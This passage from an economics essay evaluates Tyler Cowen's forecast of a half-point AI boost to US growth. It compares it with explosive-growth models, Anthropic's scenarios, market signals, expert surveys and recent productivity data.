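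Explosive growth therefore requires capital that pays for itself much faster. Capital might do so if a rack of chips could do the work of many well-paid employees. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses government tables, which record the inputs needed to produce each commodity, to calculate how quickly an economy without human labor could reproduce its physical capital.

Good ideas become harder to find, so human research needs ever more people to make progress. With the values that Jones and Tonetti use, doubling research spending eventually increases the stock of ideas by only about 26%. But AI that does research can also improve the next AI. Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles what the AI researchers can do, because each round of improvement is then larger than the last. If their abilities less than double, the gains shrink from round to round.

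Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), then both at Epoch AI, made an early version of the full case, giving three reasons why growth might become about ten times faster. First, an AI workforce could expand with the economy, as the human population once did, and a larger economy would produce more ideas. Second, that workforce could expand very quickly. Third, automating many tasks within a few years would greatly increase output in that time. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively ruled out explosive growth. Their case assumes AI that can broadly replace human labor, which Cowen does not expect for decades.

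Later work by their group, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, suggested that AI might not have to replace nearly everyone. In its model, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. Jones, by contrast, gets a one-time gain of 19% from automating half of all inputs, partly because he holds the other inputs fixed. The gap between these results shows how heavily such models depend on their assumptions.

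### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Models of research also differ on this question. Korinek and colleagues cite the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) as one in which research can drive explosive acceleration. In the model they built for Anthropic, physical tasks such as experiments hold research back, and faster innovation raises labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030. They call this a likely lower bound because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

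*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and predicts that AI will automate most AI research work within a few years. The evidence on how this affects the pace of progress is mixed. The evaluator METR, which had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

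Google DeepMind, however, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so human work remained a bottleneck even at one of the companies best placed to automate it. Even Anthropic's faster progress on well-specified tasks need not mean faster growth elsewhere, since hospitals and governments adopt models more slowly than laboratories improve them.

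Erdil's timelines are longer than those of many in the industry. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. That is still much sooner than the 20 or 30 years Cowen gives for most of the economy, and if Erdil is right, the weak links will stop limiting growth while Cowen's forecast still depends on them.

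### Anthropic's scenarios

Jones also co-wrote Anthropic's scenarios, the source of the 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% growth rates. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports how much work AI does in each scenario.

| Scenario | Share of tasks AI does by 2030 | Extra GDP by 2030 | Unemployment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | Little change |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
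| Extreme | Almost a third | 32% | Almost 12% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes a modest scenario in which AI adds slightly less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, an effect it compares to that of the internet. This scenario shows what Cowen's forecast might look like in practice. His estimate would look too low if AI were doing 12% of all tasks by 2030 and largely replacing workers in them.

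Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They leave out rapid progress in robotics and, largely for that reason, stop at 2030, so the model cannot be used to test what Cowen expects over 30 or 40 years. They also note that AI's small effect on the labor market so far is consistent with both a modest scenario and the very beginning of an extreme one.

### The 4% to 5% baseline

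Moll and Imas point out that even Anthropic's model reaches double-digit growth only in the extreme scenario. They think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years but leave open what might happen by 2080 or 2100. They expect AI to affect GDP with long and variable lags.

Their reasoning resembles Cowen's, but their baseline of 4% to 5% growth implies much larger gains. After ten years of 4.5% growth, output is about 27% higher than it would be at 2%. That is more than Jones's 19% gain from replacing all cognitive labor, and it comes in a third of the time Cowen has in mind. Output could grow that much only if bottlenecks were weaker than Jones assumes, or if new investment and ideas contributed a good deal. Their baseline may be too high, but the arguments against double-digit growth don't show that 2.5% is more likely than 4.5%.

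In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho bet money against William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen that US GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, would not grow by 15% or more within a single year by the end of 2033. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reprints the terms. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count.

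Moll and Ho risk $240,000 against $60,000, so the bet favors the fast-growth side if the chance of such a year is above 20%, and Moll and Ho if it is below. The fast-growth side may believe the chance is higher than the odds imply, because money would be worth less to them if everyone were suddenly much richer. The bet cannot settle the disagreement between Moll and Cowen, since Moll wins whether growth is 2.5% or 4.5%.

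## What history, markets, forecasts and current data show

Growth models are consistent with both 2.5% and 4.5% annual growth, so other evidence is useful. Cowen cites what happened when earlier technologies arrived and what investors and forecasters expect now. Like his arguments about bottlenecks, this evidence counts much more against explosive growth than against growth of 3% or 4%.

### Electricity and computers

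Cowen told Sana that electricity may be the best analogy for AI. He said electricity took 40 years, largely because of human and institutional bottlenecks, and that he expects AI to be quicker.

Factories had to change before electricity helped them much. Rinehart (2026) describes this in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, drawing on the economic historian Paul David's account. In older factories, a large central engine drove the machinery through belts. Electricity allowed each machine to have its own motor, but only if the owner was willing to redesign the factory. An owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric one and kept the belts gained little.

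A hospital that gives its doctors a chatbot and keeps all its old procedures is in much the same position. But electricity also needed power stations and new wiring, while AI reaches people through computers and phones they already own. Joel Hellermark of Sana suggested to Cowen that more than half of knowledge workers had begun using AI within two or three years. That is very fast, but writing memos with a chatbot doesn't reorganize work in the way that made factories more productive.

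Cowen's main precedent for the size of the boost is the spread of business software from 1995 to 1998, which he says raised productivity growth by about half a point. Published estimates are somewhat higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh's estimate of 0.6 points for total factor productivity. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) summarizes work by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who put the gain from the American digital wave at about 0.8 points a year and the gain from electricity in 1920s Europe at 1.3.

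Cowen accepts that AI is much better than the software of the 1990s, but says that quality is not the bottleneck. For this to explain why AI might add no more to growth than software did, companies would have to be about as slow to make good use of AI as they were with software, and he gives no evidence that they will be.

The software boom also ended. Smith (2026) describes it in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* as a temporary interruption of a stagnation that began in the 1970s. An extra half point of growth for ten years makes an economy about 5% larger than it would otherwise be. Cowen expects the boost from AI to last 30 or 40 years, and the 1990s are no precedent for a boost that long.

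### The steadiness of US growth

US output per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870, through the arrival of electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers. Cowen warns that anyone who can't explain this pattern should be wary of forecasts far from 2%.

Growth has been steady only when averaged over decades. Total output fell by about 13% in 1932 and rose by about 19% in 1942. The steady trend also describes growth per person, whereas Cowen's 2% and 2.5% are growth rates for the whole economy. For much of the twentieth century, the whole economy grew by more than 3% a year because the population was growing too. Cowen told Sana that American growth around 1900 was often below 1%, though he added that the numbers may be wrong.

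If the trend is as strong as Cowen thinks, it is also evidence against his own forecast. None of those technologies permanently raised growth above 2%, so the natural guess would be that AI will replace older sources of growth without raising the overall growth rate.

Smaller changes do last, however. US output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year afterward, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF. That 0.7-point drop is larger than the rise Cowen predicts, so adding half a point to 1.6% would still leave productivity growth slightly below its postwar average.

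Growth has also sped up before. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagined a farmer in 2000 BC who hears that growth will one day reach 2% and starts talking about bottlenecks. Cowen said he would tell the farmer that "it's going to take a long time", and that the two of them would agree. He is right that it was slow. Even after the Industrial Revolution began, British growth took until the mid-nineteenth century to climb from 0.6% to 2.4%. But that rise of 1.8 points is more than three times the increase he expects from AI, and it lasted. The American record since 1870 begins after that acceleration, so it cannot rule out another.

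China is a harder case for Cowen because its economy grew by about 10% a year for decades. He replies that it was catching up from poverty. Unlike the United States, China had richer countries to copy, so its companies could adopt machines and methods that had taken a century to develop. Millions of farm workers could also move into factories.

Although China was catching up with richer countries, its growth shows that a large country can build power plants, ports and housing very quickly. If AI produced useful inventions much faster than businesses adopted them, the United States would also have many existing inventions left to adopt. How quickly it adopted them would depend on the institutions that Cowen expects to be slow.

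### Interest rates and share prices

Cowen's other evidence comes from financial markets. Traders know about AI, he argues, and current prices do not forecast a very rapid transformation.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) can show whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer later want to spend some of that money now, so they borrow more and save less. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either expectation would push rates up. The economists find that higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth, and they conclude that investors do not expect transformative AI within ten years.

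The standard formula linking the real interest rate to expected growth is r = ρ + θg. Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and θ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Expected growth of 30% would give a rate of 31%, a change that would be impossible to miss. But expected growth of 2.5% would raise the rate only to 3.5%, and the real yield on ten-year US government bonds has moved between about 4% and −1% since 2000 for reasons that had little to do with AI. Interest rates are therefore a poor guide to whether AI will add half a point or one point.

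Interest rates may not even move in the expected direction. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the economist Caleb Maresca found that expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates, which reach about 35% once the economy is growing at 30%. In his later model, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the interest rate on safe assets instead falls to near zero as growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

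This could happen if AI made the future richer on average but riskier for most people. Someone who might lose a job to AI would accept a low return on safe savings. Maresca concludes that long-term bond yields are an unreliable sign of what investors think about transformative AI.

The ambiguity affects the best direct test, in which Andrews and Farboodi (*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*) looked at US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, that means investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to see extreme outcomes as less likely. But in Maresca's model, yields could fall because investors had become more confident in AI.

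Cowen predicted in a newspaper column that a true AI boom would raise real interest rates for a considerable time, because companies would need so much capital. Rising rates would be some evidence of a boom, but they could come from building data centers as well as from expected growth.

Mowshowitz rejects the market argument because he thinks the efficient market hypothesis (the theory that prices already reflect the available information) is false. Share prices since 2022 give him some support. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, writes that seven companies involved in the AI buildout have more than tripled in value since OpenAI launched ChatGPT, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. Investors in 2022 evidently did not foresee this. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, reports that people worried about AI safety gave him investment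 advice, such as "buy Nvidia", that paid off well.

One successful bet doesn't prove that anyone can beat the market, and high share prices are hard to translate into a growth forecast. The S&P 500 stood at about 7,694 in early November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). That is nearly 90% above its level when ChatGPT appeared, but AI companies could earn enormous profits even in an economy growing at 2.5%. AI shares may also be expensive partly because investors who fear losing their income to AI buy them as insurance, as in the model that Chen had AI agents develop in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026).

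Companies' spending is a better sign of optimism. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter note that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about double that. They calculate that such spending makes sense if a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. The firms could be right about their own sector while hospitals and schools change slowly, so even spending on this scale is compatible with Cowen's forecast.

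### What other forecasters expect

The largest survey on the question gives a figure that matches Cowen's. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 69 academic economists, a combined 52 AI company employees and AI policy researchers, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The answers were collected from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026.

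The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5%. Government agencies and private forecasters typically forecast 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Even employees of AI companies gave a median far below the 10% to 30% that Amodei and Aschenbrenner talk about.

The respondents' forecasts don't match Cowen's exactly, because he predicts how much AI will add to growth and they predicted total growth. Some economists expected aging, trade wars and political instability to offset part of the gain from AI, so they may think AI alone will add more than half a point. But the economy had already grown by 2.4% in 2025, so a forecast of 2.5% might mean only that growth will stay about the same.

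The researchers also asked the economists about the economy under different scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days and run research laboratories with some human help. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms all human software engineers and manages companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and industrial work. The economists put the chance of the moderate scenario at 47% and the rapid one at 14%.

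If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and experts as a whole expect around 4%. At 3.5%, the American economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, a quarter larger than at 2.5%. But the economists were very unsure, and their 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%.

These conditional forecasts are awkward for Cowen, who says he is optimistic about the technology. Economists who share his worries about slow adoption still expect a boost of about 1.5 points in the rapid scenario, so his half a point looks low if he expects AI to come close to that scenario. He could reply that the scenario includes excellent robots, which he does not count on.

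The survey does support Cowen's view that people disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Differences over AI capabilities accounted for only 5.2% of the variation in the forecasts, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*. In his post, Cowen called the survey "the best set of estimates we have".

Even so, the economists' forecast should not count as independent confirmation of Cowen's, because the two share much of the same reasoning. The economists mentioned slow and uneven adoption, human bottlenecks, energy shortages and the long delays that followed electricity and personal computers. Cowen gives the same reasons, and he says he takes his views on the speed of adoption from the experts.

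Mowshowitz objects that Cowen trusts these experts even though he says they are wrong about AI. If most economists don't take strong AI seriously, as Cowen says, their knowledge of earlier technologies may mislead them about this one. The rapid scenario partly answers the objection, because the experts had to assume very strong AI and still forecast only 3.5%. But people who have never taken such AI seriously may not work out its consequences well in a questionnaire.

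Forecasts outside the survey differ far more. The table uses estimates that Cunningham collected from Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the OECD, Aghion and Bunel, Goldman Sachs, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and Epoch AI.

| Forecast | Extra growth per year, in percentage points | Growth in what |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Total factor productivity |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | Productivity and GDP |
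| OECD, for the United States | 0.25 to 0.6 | Total factor productivity |
| Cowen | 0.5 | GDP |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 to 1.3 | Productivity |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Output per hour |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation within 20 years | About 16 | GDP |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | About 27 | World output |

Acemoglu gets his low figure by assuming that AI can affect 20% of tasks and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. In his calculation, AI saves 27% of the labor cost of each automated task, and labor is a little under 60% of total costs. Multiplying these numbers gives a gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. He leaves out new products and faster scientific progress, which matter most to people who expect high growth.

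Epoch AI's figure also calls for caution because Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE, said he did not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years.

Cowen's forecast is about seven times Acemoglu's but low compared with the others. Gains in total factor productivity encourage companies to invest, so output per hour rises by more than total factor productivity does. The OECD's range for output per hour is 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, so Cowen's half point is near the bottom of that range if people work the same hours.

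### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

AI can raise GDP through companies' spending on data centers and through workers producing more with the models. Cowen's forecast is mainly about the gains from using AI, because construction spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising.

The data center boom is large but has added little to GDP so far. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The effect was small because the United States imported about three quarters of what the extra money bought. Including the boom in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, raised his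 estimate to about 0.6%.

Those are total gains since mid-2024, so they amount to roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points of growth a year. In Furman's simulation, growth would be about half a point lower in the year after the construction boom ended and the stock gains disappeared. A year of 2.5% growth during the boom would therefore be weak evidence for or against Cowen's argument.

Productivity is a better test. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth in the third quarter alone was much faster, at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But that rate is what growth would be if the quarter's gain of about 0.9% were repeated for a full year, and quarterly figures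 vary a lot.

By Furman's calculation, productivity growth has averaged 2.1% since the end of 2019. That is half a point above the 1.6% average since 2007, the same size as the boost Cowen predicts from AI, but the period starts three years before ChatGPT, too early to credit AI for the increase. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also conclude that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They find that AI has had small effects on total productivity so far, though they think large and lasting ones are likely.

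The economist Erik Brynjolfsson reads the data more favorably. He estimated that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Employers added only 181,000 jobs that year while output kept growing. Brynjolfsson thinks the economy is moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it, but says it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm this.

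Later data weakened Brynjolfsson's case. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 at 2.8%, close to his figure. The bureau then lowered that to 2.5%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Average productivity for all of 2025 was only 2.1% higher than for 2024. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* lists growth of 3.0% for 2024, so measured by annual averages, productivity growth slowed in the year when Brynjolfsson thinks it sped up.

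Weak figures now don't rule out a large effect later. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, explains the delay with the "J-curve", an idea Brynjolfsson helped develop. Companies first spend money and working hours on learning to use a new technology, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. Furman described something similar in an interview in Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?", July 2026). He said some firms are less productive for now because they are paying people to experiment, most barely use AI, and perhaps 10% have learned to gain a lot from it.

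In the same interview, Furman guessed that AI had contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019, far less than half a point a year. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD calculated that total factor productivity was falling in 2026. By November, Furman saw early signs of gains from using AI but called them "debatable and not large".

Furman is more optimistic than Cowen about future growth, though. He expects growth in output per hour to rise from 1.5% to around 2.5% a year. If AI causes most of that increase, its effect would be nearly twice Cowen's half point. Furman too dismisses growth of 10%.

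### What GDP misses

Some benefits of AI would not appear in these figures, even if those benefits became large. When office workers use the time AI saves them for leisure, output and recorded hours stay the same, so measured productivity does not change. Cowen told Sana that he thinks the total gain in leisure is already pretty large.

New goods cause a different problem because statisticians measure real growth by comparing prices from one year to the next, and a cure for pancreatic cancer, for example, would have no earlier price. Cowen describes its price as falling from infinity to a finite sum, which gives no sensible growth rate. GDP would include what patients paid for the cure but not the value of the extra years of life beyond that amount.

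These gaps don't help to predict the growth rate, since GDP also left out much of the value of antibiotics and electric light.

AI's own output is hard to measure too. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* excerpts work by Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of GDP. They find that its quality-adjusted output was growing by about 2,600% a year as data centers expanded, chips became more efficient and, above all, algorithms improved.

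Growth of 2,600% means 27 times as much output after one year. Users' benefits grew less than 27-fold because they ask for the most valuable work first and use much of the extra capacity for less important things. Economists who measure AI by what people pay for it will therefore see a small industry, while those who measure its quality-adjusted output will see explosive growth in that industry, even if the rest of the economy has hardly changed.
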